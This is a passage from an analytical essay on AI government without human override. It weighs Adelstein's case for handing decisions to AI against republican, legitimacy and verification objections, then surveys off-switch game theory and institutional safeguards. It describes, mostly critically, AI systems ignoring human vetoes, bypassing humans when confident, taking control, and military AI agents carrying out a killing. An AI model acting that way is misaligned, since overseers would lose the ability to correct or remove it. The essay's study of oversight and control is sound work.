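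Human extinction might leave room for another civilisation. MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop advanced technology in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. This would not bring humanity back, and it assumes that humans left no other intelligent agents behind, which would be false if an AI government outlived its subjects.

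## Would a competent and well-meaning AI government still be a loss?

Most of the losses described so far come from an AI government that makes bad mistakes or wants the wrong things. Suppose instead that it is wiser than any cabinet, takes no bribes and sincerely wants people to flourish. Its subjects would be giving up self-government for better government, and some writers on AI think this would be a good exchange.

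### The case for a good AI ruler

Human government can be arbitrary. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum cases, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants, while another judge in the same building granted it to 5%. Some applicants presumably faced deportation because of which judge they were assigned. A competent AI would treat similar cases alike, read every page of every file, and have no relatives to favor when awarding contracts.

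In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes the more ambitious argument that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He argues that evolution did not select people for goodness, whereas developers can try to make an AI as honest and compassionate as they like. He also thinks a superintelligent system would be more likely to get difficult facts right and could respond to threats that develop too fast for human officials. Adelstein thinks Anthropic's Claude is not yet coherent enough to be president, but if it were, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

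Much of Adelstein's argument concerns moral error. Nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, such as torturing suspects or exploiting foreigners, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. He thinks our own errors may include ignoring the suffering of wild animals and, in future, of conscious software. He doubts that advice from a wise AI would be enough to correct us, because people who conclude that eating meat is wrong seldom stop eating it. He therefore wants AI systems to make the decisions themselves and to keep revising their values as they reflect.

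Adelstein guesses that a future run on a fair compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody steered by moral values would have less than 10% of the compromise's value, or less than 1% of the best. If these guesses are anywhere near right, almost any loss of human control would be worth accepting to get a future closer to the best one.

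But the guesses are mostly about what a civilisation does with the resources of distant space, and have little to do with who should administer a country's taxes. Adelstein suggests a deal in which people keep control of the solar system and AI systems direct the rest. No AI would need to govern anybody on Earth under that deal, so the largest benefits he describes are not a reason to put an AI in charge of a country.

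He also attaches conditions, which an AI should meet before people hand over most critical decisions.

| Condition | What Adelstein asks for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI has no hidden motives, from its conduct when it could get away with misbehaving or from inspecting its workings |
| Skill in philosophy | A real interest in moral truth, with ability that professional philosophers might judge to be beyond the best humans |
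| Openness to change | Values that change in response to good reasons, and no wish to fix its present values for ever |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that do not change without a good reason |
| Intelligence | Enough for the decisions in question, and immense superiority before it takes most of them |
| Testing | Success in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then a period of advising people on high-stakes decisions |

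Current models do not meet them. Adelstein himself says that today's systems lack stable preferences, and the replacement tests support this, since many models' advice depended on the role they played. He also wants any early handoff to be reversible, so he is not proposing that a country abolish human override as soon as a model passes some tests.

### Why not keep a human veto?

Adelstein argues that giving humans a veto over a wise AI would not improve its decisions, just as letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play. If the AI usually judges better than people do, people who overrule it will usually be wrong.

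A human veto can be worth having even if most of the vetoes are mistakes. Suppose an AI government makes 1,000 major decisions, ten of which would be disastrous. A human panel blocks half of the disasters but also, through ignorance, 2% of the good decisions. It prevents five disasters and loses about 20 good policies, so four out of five of its vetoes are wrong. The veto is still worthwhile if a disaster does more than about four times as much harm as a good policy does good. This differs from a beginner vetoing Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, because the beginner would almost never catch a blunder and a bad move can lose only a game.

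Adelstein's better argument is that people would block the good decisions that went against their deepest prejudices. A legislature of slave owners might well have taken a wise AI adviser's advice about drains but ignored its advice about slavery. An AI that could impose abolition would have done enormous good. But enslaved people had no vote, and giving them one would also have helped, without putting everyone under a ruler that nobody could remove.

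### Sparrow and the kind master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that being kept this way would be a problem even if the owner were kind. Most safety researchers would instead want to know how to make sure the owner is kind.

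Sparrow draws on republicanism, a tradition in political theory unrelated to the American Republican Party. The tradition's leading modern proponent is the philosopher Philip Pettit.

1. People are free only if nobody is in a position to interfere with their choices whenever they like. It is not enough that nobody happens to be interfering.
2. Someone who can interfere arbitrarily dominates them. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them.
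3. A superintelligent AI could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
4. It could therefore interfere arbitrarily, however kind it was.
5. So it would dominate people, and they would be unfree even if it never harmed them.

Republicans accept some interference by government, such as a tax law, if people can challenge it in public, in court and at elections, as they can in a well-run democracy. Sparrow says that power must be "hostage to reason", which means that a government has to justify what it does and that citizens who reject the justification can stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing the government. An AI government might explain its decisions well, but it could continue with them even if its subjects were not convinced.

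In Sparrow's argument, people cannot resist the AI because it is more intelligent than they are. A much less capable AI would also be impossible to resist if it commanded the police and the army, so the argument applies to any AI government without human override.

A defender might propose an AI that is certain never to want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that the AI would have to be unable, not merely unwilling, to act against people's interests. He doubts that anyone could build this limit into a superintelligence. Even if someone could, the AI's fixed idea of people's interests might differ from the people's own.

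Nobody will be certain that the AI will always be kind. If people could be, it is hard to say what they would gain from being able to stop it, but living with the uncertainty changes how they behave. A teacher who thinks the government's new curriculum is a mistake might praise it anyway. The AI has never punished a critic, but she has to wonder whether it might, and whether her daughter's university application will pass through the same system. Sparrow expects many women and employees to recognise this from their own lives, since anyone who depends on a powerful person's moods learns to anticipate them. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and the teacher would fail it even if the AI would never punish her.

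### Are voters already dominated?

An obvious reply is that hardly anyone controls the government now. If 50 million voters each tossed a coin, one extra vote would break a tie about once in 9,000 elections. In real elections the chance is usually much smaller. One reader of Adelstein's essay on Forethought's newsletter concluded that in a large country, democracy is better than dictatorship mainly because democracies govern better. If so, people would have no grounds for complaint about an AI that governed better still.

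This argument treats voting as the only form of control, and looks at one voter at a time. Deanna Amato had only one vote, but her court case helped to end Robodebt. Ten million voters together can also remove a government, and ministers know it. Under an AI government without override, even ten million people could not remove the government or overrule its decisions.

The reply has some force for people who always lose. An unpopular small minority may never share in removing a government, and if the courts are weak, how it is treated depends largely on the majority. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds a milder form of the problem in the European Union. Member governments, the European Parliament and judges can all block the unelected European Commission, but critics still complain that voters have too little say. Domination comes in degrees, and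 every large democracy contains some of it.

A right to dismiss the AI would answer much of Sparrow's objection. If voters could vote it out every five years and be certain it would leave, it would have to keep enough of them satisfied, and it would no longer be governing without human override. But someone whose account was wrongly frozen could not wait four years for the next vote, and the majority might not care about her case. She would also need a court that could overrule a single decision. The right would also be worth little if the AI counted the votes and commanded the police who were supposed to enforce the result. Its departure would then depend on its goodwill, and republicans object to that dependence.

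However, freedom from domination is one good among others. Sparrow accepts that people might in some circumstances be right to agree to become an AI's pets, although he thinks they should see this as a threat, not a promise. A country in a famine or civil war might reasonably accept a kind master who could end it. A stable, prosperous democracy would be giving up much more for a much smaller benefit.

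### Decisions that people cannot understand

Even someone who cares little about domination may want people to be able to understand the government decisions that bind them. Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, argues that relying on algorithms can undermine a government's legitimacy, meaning its right to coerce people, even when the results are good.

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, much as prices do in a market and rules do in a bureaucracy, rather than one in which machines seize power. He is more concerned that such systems may reach decisions in ways people cannot follow than that they collect data in secret, which worries many people. A tax system might pick people for audit using a combination of factors too complex to put into ordinary language. An official could have full authority to cancel each audit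 and still have no sensible basis for doing so.

Whether a competent and well-meaning AI government would still be a loss depends on where legitimacy comes from. On one view, only a procedure's results count, such as whether it reduces crime or poverty. On another, the procedure itself must treat people properly, for instance by letting them understand it and take part. Danaher thinks both matter. If only results counted, a court could abuse witnesses whenever this led to more accurate verdicts. A respectful process that reliably produced terrible decisions would be beyond criticism if only procedure counted.

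Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's puzzle about rule by experts. If political questions have better and worse answers, and some people are better at finding them, then giving those people power should produce better decisions. Anyone who judges governments purely by results seems forced to accept rule by the experts. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms. As the algorithms improve, the reason to defer to them gets stronger and everyone else has less to contribute.

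Danaher thinks rejecting the algorithms would be morally undesirable because it would mean giving up real benefits, but he doubts that people can keep the algorithms and still take a meaningful part in the decisions. He is somewhat too pessimistic about the systems that governments use now. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, who had their own information about the families, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. People can contest a decision without understanding the algorithm if they can show that the result is wrong and somebody has the power to change it, but under an AI government no human would have that power.

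Estlund objects to rule by experts because knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to command. A doctor may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but she may not force him to eat it. Most people would agree if his diet harmed only himself. Government is a harder case because one person's bad vote affects everyone else. Adelstein points out that nobody demands a public vote on which cancer treatments to develop, and that few people object to keeping children from voting. But the adults who decide for children answer to courts and to other adults, and children get the vote when they grow up, whereas the subjects of an AI government would stay in the position of children for life.

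### When the gap in ability is very large

Rost argues that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that rulers and subjects think in roughly similar ways. A judge may write a 200-page opinion that hardly anyone reads, but a diligent citizen could follow it. A superintelligent ruler might rely on reasoning that no human could follow even with a complete record of it.

Rost distinguishes this from ordinary secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not let it determine sentences. COMPAS was a simple statistical model that people could have understood if the developer had published it. But publishing a program's reasoning won't help if no human can understand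 it.

The gap would also weaken several safeguards at once. A central bank may be hard to understand, but legislators can question its governor, see whether prices are rising too fast and eventually appoint someone else. If one of these checks works badly, the others still work, but all of them depend on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Rost argues that legislators facing a far more capable AI could not follow its explanations, tell whether it had done well or be sure that a penalty would take effect.

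People could perhaps judge an AI government by its results. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient can trust her doctor without studying pharmacology, because she can see whether she gets better. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI rule, but doubts that it would work if the gap between the AI and the people it governed were very large. People would have to know what would have happened under another government, and an AI that was remaking the whole economy would leave them little to compare it with. It could also anticipate how people would measure its success and influence the measurements, even without lying.

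Rost applies six tests to an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate and a formal human override, a much milder arrangement than an AI government. The authority fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, the dependence of everything on a single system and the growth of that system's powers. Its powers would tend to grow because lawmakers who saw it perform well would give it more to do, emergencies would push it beyond its mandate, and the boundaries between policy areas are vague. Rost thinks the other two failures, domination and the lack of reasons that people can understand, require new political theory.

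Rost answers the suspicion that an AI was always going to fail tests taken from democratic theory by noting that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability, and algorithmic sentencing does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the tests are not rigged to fail everything, but not that a government must pass all of them, and someone who cares only about outcomes will not be persuaded.

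Rost may also overestimate how much of government would become incomprehensible. Some solutions are much easier to check than to find. A national railway timetable is very hard to design, but anyone can check whether it puts two trains on the same track at the same time. Other decisions are hard mainly because people want different things. If an AI closes a village school to pay for a hospital ward, its forecasts of costs and deaths may be excellent, but the villagers and the patients will still disagree about what matters more. Superior intelligence clearly helps a ruler make such decisions only if moral questions have correct answers that it can discover, as Adelstein hopes and many philosophers doubt.

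### Running your own life and running the country

An AI can become very powerful without making anyone else powerless. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes the power to do things from power over other people. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and able to do more, and the patients who survive can do more too. But if one person dominates another, the other is necessarily worse off in that respect. Bales warns against concluding that humans will lose power just because AI will gain the ability to do many things.

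He describes three ways people might lose it. The last column of the table shows how they apply to a well-meaning AI government.

| Loss | What it means | Would a kind AI government cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | An AI has illegitimate power over people | Yes on Sparrow's view, even if it never uses the power |
| Incapacitation | People cannot build good lives for themselves | Probably not, and many might live better |
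| Disenfranchisement | People have no influence over how society develops | Yes, in the territory it governs |

Bales mostly discusses AI systems that do not care about people. He thinks the worst outcomes depend on such systems having goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. They would also have more reason to take control of people if they were able to but still needed human labour or feared human resistance, and if force worked better for them than trade. These conditions may never arise, but an AI government would have power over people from its first day, whatever its goals.

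Losing political control doesn't have to make daily life less free. Another reader on Forethought's newsletter observed that most people already have little political power, and might have more control over their own lives under a benevolent emperor than they do today. If an AI government gave a single mother good child care, safe streets and a choice of jobs, she could do many things she can't do now, and it would be odd to tell her that she had lost the freedom that mattered most.

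She might, however, be unable to keep her personal freedom. Under British rule, the people of Hong Kong never elected their governor, but for decades they could mostly work, worship, publish and travel as they pleased. They owed much of this to courts and to a parliament in London that they did not control. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law, and the authorities then jailed opposition politicians and newspaper editors. Residents could not vote out the people responsible. Political control is partly a way of protecting personal freedom, so people without political control keep their personal freedom only as long as the ruler wishes.

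Adelstein replies that human rule may disenfranchise far more beings than AI rule would. If software can be conscious, digital minds could eventually vastly outnumber people, and keeping humans in power would deny nearly all of those minds a say. If they were given political rights, AI would make most decisions under ordinary liberal principles.

Bales answers in a footnote that if a society already had enough AI systems to outvote people, it might be just for them to do so, but it doesn't follow that people should create such a society. Votes for software would also be easy to abuse. In a country with 30 million human voters, a company that could run 31 million loyal copies of a conscious AI would have a permanent majority.

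### Who would know that it governs well?

So far the AI's wisdom and kindness have been assumptions. In practice somebody would have to verify them before handing over power, and commenters on Adelstein's essay thought this was the weakest part of his plan. Philosophers disagree about the questions the AI is supposed to settle, so there are no agreed answers to check its answers against. One commenter would not trust moral reasoning from something that has no body and does not risk death.

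Adelstein's main reply is that his claim is conditional, and that people should not hand over power if they can't establish that an AI is aligned and good at philosophy. He expects that they will be able to tell fairly soon after advanced AI arrives, and suggests handing over more power as the evidence improves. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed training AI systems to weigh evidence by different rules and seeing whether they reached the same conclusions. Agreement would be some evidence, but models from different companies already tend to make the same mistakes. Another idea was to use AI to design tests of an AI's philosophy. His interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that AI systems could evaluate themselves well enough.

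Even a perfect trial would be limited evidence of safety. If a system makes 1,000 grave decisions without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that its disaster rate is below about three in 1,000. A government that made 1,000 such decisions a year might still cause up to about three disasters a year. This estimate also assumes that the system's decisions in office would resemble those in the trial, when people could still take power back.

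Adelstein's conditions also conflict with each other. He wants an AI whose values will change as it reflects, so it will eventually govern by different values from the ones people tested. One commenter asked what would happen if an aligned AI concluded that human values were wrong. It might then have a reason to take control whether or not people agreed. An AI with fixed values would be easier to test but would carry today's moral mistakes into the future, which is what Adelstein most wants to avoid.

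The other practical worry is that someone could capture the AI. Whoever has access to its code and training can rewrite it, whereas nobody can rewrite the minds of a whole civil service. If the AI runs the state, whoever rewrites it gains control of the police, the courts and the treasury together. A commenter argued that, given enough time, somebody will almost certainly succeed. If the chance were 1% each year, it would be about 63% over a century, although better security might reduce the yearly risk.

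Adelstein suggests building the system through an international project, or requiring leading models from several companies to agree before they act, with human and AI investigators looking for collusion. He told the commenter that an AI controlled by a corporation would presumably not be virtuous, and so would not qualify. The commenter replied that a company could build a truly virtuous AI and alter it after the handoff.

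The commenter seems right about this, because a test of character can't show who will later have access to the code. Requiring several models to agree would help, since a plotter would have to alter all of them. But the models would sometimes disagree, and the state would still have to act. If people settle the disagreement, they have kept an override, while if another AI settles it, plotters need only take control of that one. A country can't avoid the problem by making the AI impossible to alter either, since nobody could then correct its mistakes.

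### Would people accept it?

Spain's IE University polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries in January 2019, before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. A quarter said they would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019).

A more recent American poll found stronger support among young voters. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power*, 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported giving an advanced AI authority over most public policy, 49% opposed it and 10% were unsure. 35% were strongly opposed and 21% strongly in favour. The poll had 1,496 respondents and a margin of error of three points, according to The Christian Post's *41 percent young adults support giving AI broad govt powers*. The poll also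 found that 36% would let AI control individual rights, including those concerning speech, religion and property.

The poll was a joint project with the Heartland Institute, a free-market group that saw the result as a sign that young people are disillusioned with the current system. The question asked about taking power from most human lawmakers "if AI continues to improve", according to The Washington Times (2025). That wording encourages people to imagine a better AI than today's. The question does not mention the police or whether voters could change their minds later. Some of the 41% may have been expressing a low opinion of Congress.

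Other surveys suggest more caution. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* found that people in Britain and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to handing it democratic decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reported that in August 2026, 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI and 25% preferred minimal regulation. The share who said they were angry about AI had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Even among people who used AI every day, 48% were worried.

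None of these polls asked about a government that commands the army and that nobody can overrule, so they are weak evidence of how much support it would have. Even a large majority in favour would justify the choice less than a majority does in an ordinary election. Voters who choose a bad president bind themselves and their neighbours for a few years, whereas a vote for an AI government without override would also bind everyone born afterwards, who might think the exchange a bad one and could not undo it.

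## Could an AI government be built so that people can take power back?

Voters would risk much less by accepting an AI government if they or their children could later dismiss it. Some researchers have tried to work out what kind of AI would agree to be overruled. Others have proposed laws and institutions that would leave people with enough power to depend less on the AI's agreement.

### The off-switch game

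*The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. When the robot has thought of something to do for the human, it can do it at once and disable its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose an AI government is thinking of closing a railway line. It believes there is a 70% chance that this would be worth +10 to the country and a 30% chance that it would be worth −20. If it simply acts, the expected value is

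0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

If it asks a minister who always judges correctly, she will allow the good closure and block the bad one, which is then worth nothing. The expected value of asking is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The system therefore does better to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with these aims never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, even when it is very confident. If she says no, it learns that the action would have been a mistake.

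Real ministers make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, whether the closure is good or bad, asking is worth

7 × (1 − *e*) − 6 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This is more than 1 when *e* is below about 0.46, so the system should ask even a minister who is only slightly better than a coin toss. But the more confident the system is, the lower the minister's error rate must be for it to ask.

| How sure the AI is that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect judge | Asking is better if the human errs less than |
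|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A system that is completely certain will defer only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model: if the human is fallible, the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is somewhat uncertain about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. An AI government might come to see its citizens as similarly unfit to switch it off.

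If the system's confidence is justified, ignoring the minister is better for the country, at least in this model. The danger is that the system may be overconfident. Suppose it is 99% sure of decisions that turn out well only 70% of the time, and the minister errs in 10% of cases. The system calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and asking only 8.9, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth 1 and asking would have been worth 5.7. People who could see this from the results would be unable to correct the system, because it would be just as sure that they were wrong.

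Developers could make the system less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which for a government is very large.

### What the game assumes

The minister may also err at different rates on good and bad proposals. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) covers this case. If she signs everything, asking her is worth 1, the same as acting without asking. The system would then gain nothing by asking, and even a short delay would be a reason not to. So officials who approve every recommendation would weaken both their own control over the system and its reason to consult them.

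The system also has to hear the answer correctly. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like a certain hotel. Asking her raises the expected value only from 40 to 40.5. If the assistant would mistake yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book the room without asking. An AI government that thought it knew voters' real wishes could likewise treat a lost referendum as a misheard answer. Neth adds that the argument for asking depends on how the system makes decisions. A system that gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, may reasonably avoid information that could mislead it.

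*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops another assumption, that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The assistant knows which version of her operating system the code was written for, but only she knows which version she has. Code for the newer version could crash a computer running the older one, while code for the older version fails harmlessly on the newer one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. If it asks only about code for the newer version and runs code for the older version without asking, the average payoff rises to 1.75, so bypassing her some of the time is best for her too.

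Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that knows everything a human knows never needs to defer to her, even if she reasons perfectly. An AI government that read every file its ministers read, and millions more, would be close to this position. Briefing the ministers better might not help, because in some versions of their model the AI defers less when the human learns more.

All these models assume an AI that is trying to do what is good for people, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a change that developers could apply to any goal they give an AI. The system would shut down when somebody pressed a shutdown button, would not stop anyone from pressing it, and would not try to get it pressed. An extension is meant to make any new agents the system creates accept shutdown too, which matters for a government that would have to build its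 own successors.

For a government, the game's most important assumption is that people hold the switch. In the game, if the robot waits and the human says no, the robot is switched off. Under an AI government, parliament could say no, but the system would have to carry out its own removal, for instance by ordering its police to let engineers into the data centre. The game also has only one human, so a system governing millions of people who disagree would have to decide whose "no" counted.

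### AIs that put the law before their masters

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents working for a government should refuse illegal orders, even from the people they serve. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do their principal more harm than good. In one of its scenarios, set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her election rival, an order that human officers might have refused or reported. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

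Under the plan by O'Keefe and colleagues, AI agents would have to follow the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, but not necessarily every regulation, and they could take some risk when the law was unclear. Older proposals of this kind usually relied on programmers to translate statutes into code, but language models can read the statutes directly. The agents would have legal duties without legal rights, so the plan does not require anyone to treat them as persons. Because governments and their officials are often immune from lawsuits, O'Keefe and colleagues want anyone deploying an agent in government to show that it follows the law before it is deployed.

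Under an AI government, someone would have to decide what the law requires. If the system accepts every court ruling against it, judges can overrule it, so people keep part of their override. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it can ignore any ruling it thinks is mistaken.

A parliament can also pass a law that destroys the rule of law. In March 1933, with Communist deputies in prison or in hiding and stormtroopers lining the hall, the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. An AI system built to follow the law would have to distinguish such an act from an ordinary statute, and people would have to hope that it did so correctly.

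A licensing authority could keep a system that failed the test out of office, but nobody could enforce the duty to obey the law once the system commanded the police.

### Shared consent and limits on force

A more direct approach is to restrict autonomous weapons. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests requiring several people to authorise such weapons before they can act, limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command, and confining the weapons to certain areas. According to the paper, only a Pentagon directive governs these weapons in the United States, and the Pentagon could withdraw it at any time.

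Each armed machine might carry a chip that unlocks its weapon only after verifying digital signatures from any three of five people, such as the president, the defence minister, the speaker of parliament, the chief justice and the head of the army. If each had a 10% chance of supporting an unlawful attack, and they decided independently, the chance that at least three would support it would be about 0.9%. Their decisions would not be independent if the president had chosen the other four.

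American nuclear missile crews can launch only if two officers act together. But the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, so this rule restrains a rogue officer much better than a rogue president. Requiring more people to act together to carry out an order would not help much if one person, or one AI system, gave all the orders.

Stopping force should probably be easier than starting it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) begins with the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and for more than 20 minutes riders passed him without pressing the button. He died ten days later. But someone can also press the button for no reason and make passengers fall. If any one of the five officials could halt the machines, that official could prevent many abuses, but a frightened or bribed official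 could also disarm the police during a riot.

Limits on how much force each commander controls follow similar reasoning. If no commander controls more than a twentieth of the armed robots, a coup needs several commanders to agree. For an AI, the limit would have to apply to all its copies combined, since 20 copies of one program might behave like a single commander.

These rules would last only as long as people made, inspected and replaced the chips that enforce them. An AI that ran the arms factories could build weapons without the chips. If the chips did work, people could still override the AI's use of force, so it would be a powerful administrator rather than a government that nobody could overrule.

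### Separate AIs for separate branches

A country could also give its treasury, police and courts different AI systems, each able to block the others. The systems would need different developers, training data and computers, and ideally different people with the authority to replace each one.

Shared faults would still weaken the arrangement. Suppose the treasury's AI decides a million cases a year and gets 10,000 wrong, and the court's AI catches 90% of those mistakes, leaving 1,000 uncorrected. If half of the mistakes come from a fault that both AIs share, the court's AI will miss all 5,000 of those and a tenth of the rest, leaving 5,500 uncorrected. Such an overlap is quite plausible, given how often models from different companies make the same mistakes.

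Forethought proposes a more modest version in which people still run each branch. Legislators and judges would have their own AI tools so that they can keep up with an automated executive. Forethought also suggests keeping complete logs of how the government uses AI and automatically reporting suspicious behaviour to overseers such as congressional committees. AI may even be easier to audit than officials, since it can leave a record of its reasoning.

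These measures would let a judge see that the police AI was disobeying her, but they would not make it obey. Giving the courts their own force would help if it was strong enough to resist the police, but two armed AI systems with incompatible orders could start a civil war.

### Keeping people able to govern

To take power back, people must still be able to govern. Around the turn of the century, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars because satellites seemed to have made the skill obsolete. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because an enemy might attack the satellites. A government could similarly keep some offices running without AI.

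Suppose a country once had 10,000 tax assessors, and each experienced assessor can train two new ones a year. The country can rebuild the service in a little over two years if it keeps 1,000 assessors, but will need more than six if it keeps only ten. The 1,000 would need real work, so the government might send them a random tenth of all cases to decide from start to finish. This would also show how the AI's decisions compared with those of people working on similar cases, which citizens might otherwise have no way of knowing.

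Reviewing the AI's decisions would not give officials enough practice to govern without it. People can usually judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves. An official who has only ever chosen between three finished plans has never had to devise one or carry one out when half the staff were ill. Her comments might sound sensible for years after her office had lost the ability to do the job.

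The same applies to force. A human police service and army could retake the government if the AI refused to leave, provided they were strong enough and did not rely on the AI for their radios, fuel and weapons. Of the designs considered here, this is the only one that doesn't need the AI's cooperation when people try to take power back. It is also the most expensive, and it would look more wasteful every year that the AI governed well. A finance minister looking for savings might cut it, since machines would do the work of thousands of its staff better.

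### Mandates that expire

An AI's authority could end on a fixed date unless people renewed it. This would be useful when officials are overworked or cannot agree, because their inaction would end the AI's authority, whereas under a veto it would leave the AI in charge.

Parliaments have long used this method to control armies. After 1689 the English parliament authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time, so a king who stopped calling parliament would soon have lost the legal power to punish deserters by court martial. Under the US Constitution, Congress still cannot fund the army for more than two years at a time.

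Expiry dates are easy to extend, though. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the US government new surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly and then made 14 of them permanent. An AI government that had run the hospitals well for five years would have a very strong case for another five, especially if nobody else knew how to run them.

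An English king could not easily ignore the deadline because he needed soldiers and taxpayers, who might take it seriously. An AI that commanded machines would not need them. The machines themselves could require a new human signature every month and stop without one, but as with the weapon chips, somebody would have to keep the AI from replacing the part that checks for it. Shutting everything down when the mandate expires could also be dangerous. Expiry should probably stop the AI from issuing new orders but leave services such as water pumps running, and human staff would have to be ready to take over.

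### Autonomy Under Law

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) sets out the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, the most detailed recent attempt to build legal limits into AI systems.

1. A registry records each AI system and ties it to one or more identified legal persons.
2. A digital legal document, cryptographically linked to the system, sets out its authority.
3. When the system tries to act, software checks the act against that document and against the legislation and court decisions in force at the time.
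4. Revoking the authority works as a "legal kill switch".

If a tax system tried to seize a house, the check could confirm that a named ministry was responsible, that the statute allowed seizure for a debt of that size, and that no court had suspended the power that morning. Robodebt kept using an unlawful method for years after tribunal members began to reject it. It might have stopped sooner if it had been required to apply new rulings automatically. Someone would still have had to decide that rulings on individual debts applied to everyone.

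Blycha and colleagues focus mostly on who is liable when companies' AI agents deal with one another, but they also discuss governments and armed forces, where an accountable officer would fit into the chain of command. They list testing the architecture in practice as an open question and AI systems outside the framework as a limitation.

Under this scheme, the legal person responsible for a government system could be the state itself, so an AI that ran the state would be accountable to itself. The AI would also control the registry unless an independent body did, and that body would need protection from the government's police. The scheme could make it much clearer when an AI had exceeded its authority, but it would not give anyone the power to stop the AI.

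### What the law already reserves to people

Some laws already require human involvement in particular decisions. Three of them cover nuclear weapons, high-risk AI and automated decisions about individuals.

| Law | What it reserves to people | Scope | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | US nuclear weapons | A statement of policy, with no penalty attached |
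| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to oversee, override and stop a high-risk system | Listed uses, including many in public benefits, policing, migration and courts | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and some minor tasks |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which may not rest solely on automated processing | Personal data under EU law | Allows contracts, explicit consent and laws with safeguards; police work has separate rules |

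Under the American provision, AI should not compromise the principle of human action. The provision still allows an AI to analyse warnings or advise the president, and an AI that wrongly convinced a president that missiles were coming could do terrible harm without launching anything. Apart from specific provisions like this one, Congress has not passed a general law on stopping AI systems, according to Perez.

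Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it safely with a button or something similar. The act also requires a form of shared authorisation when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt. These duties are not yet binding. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

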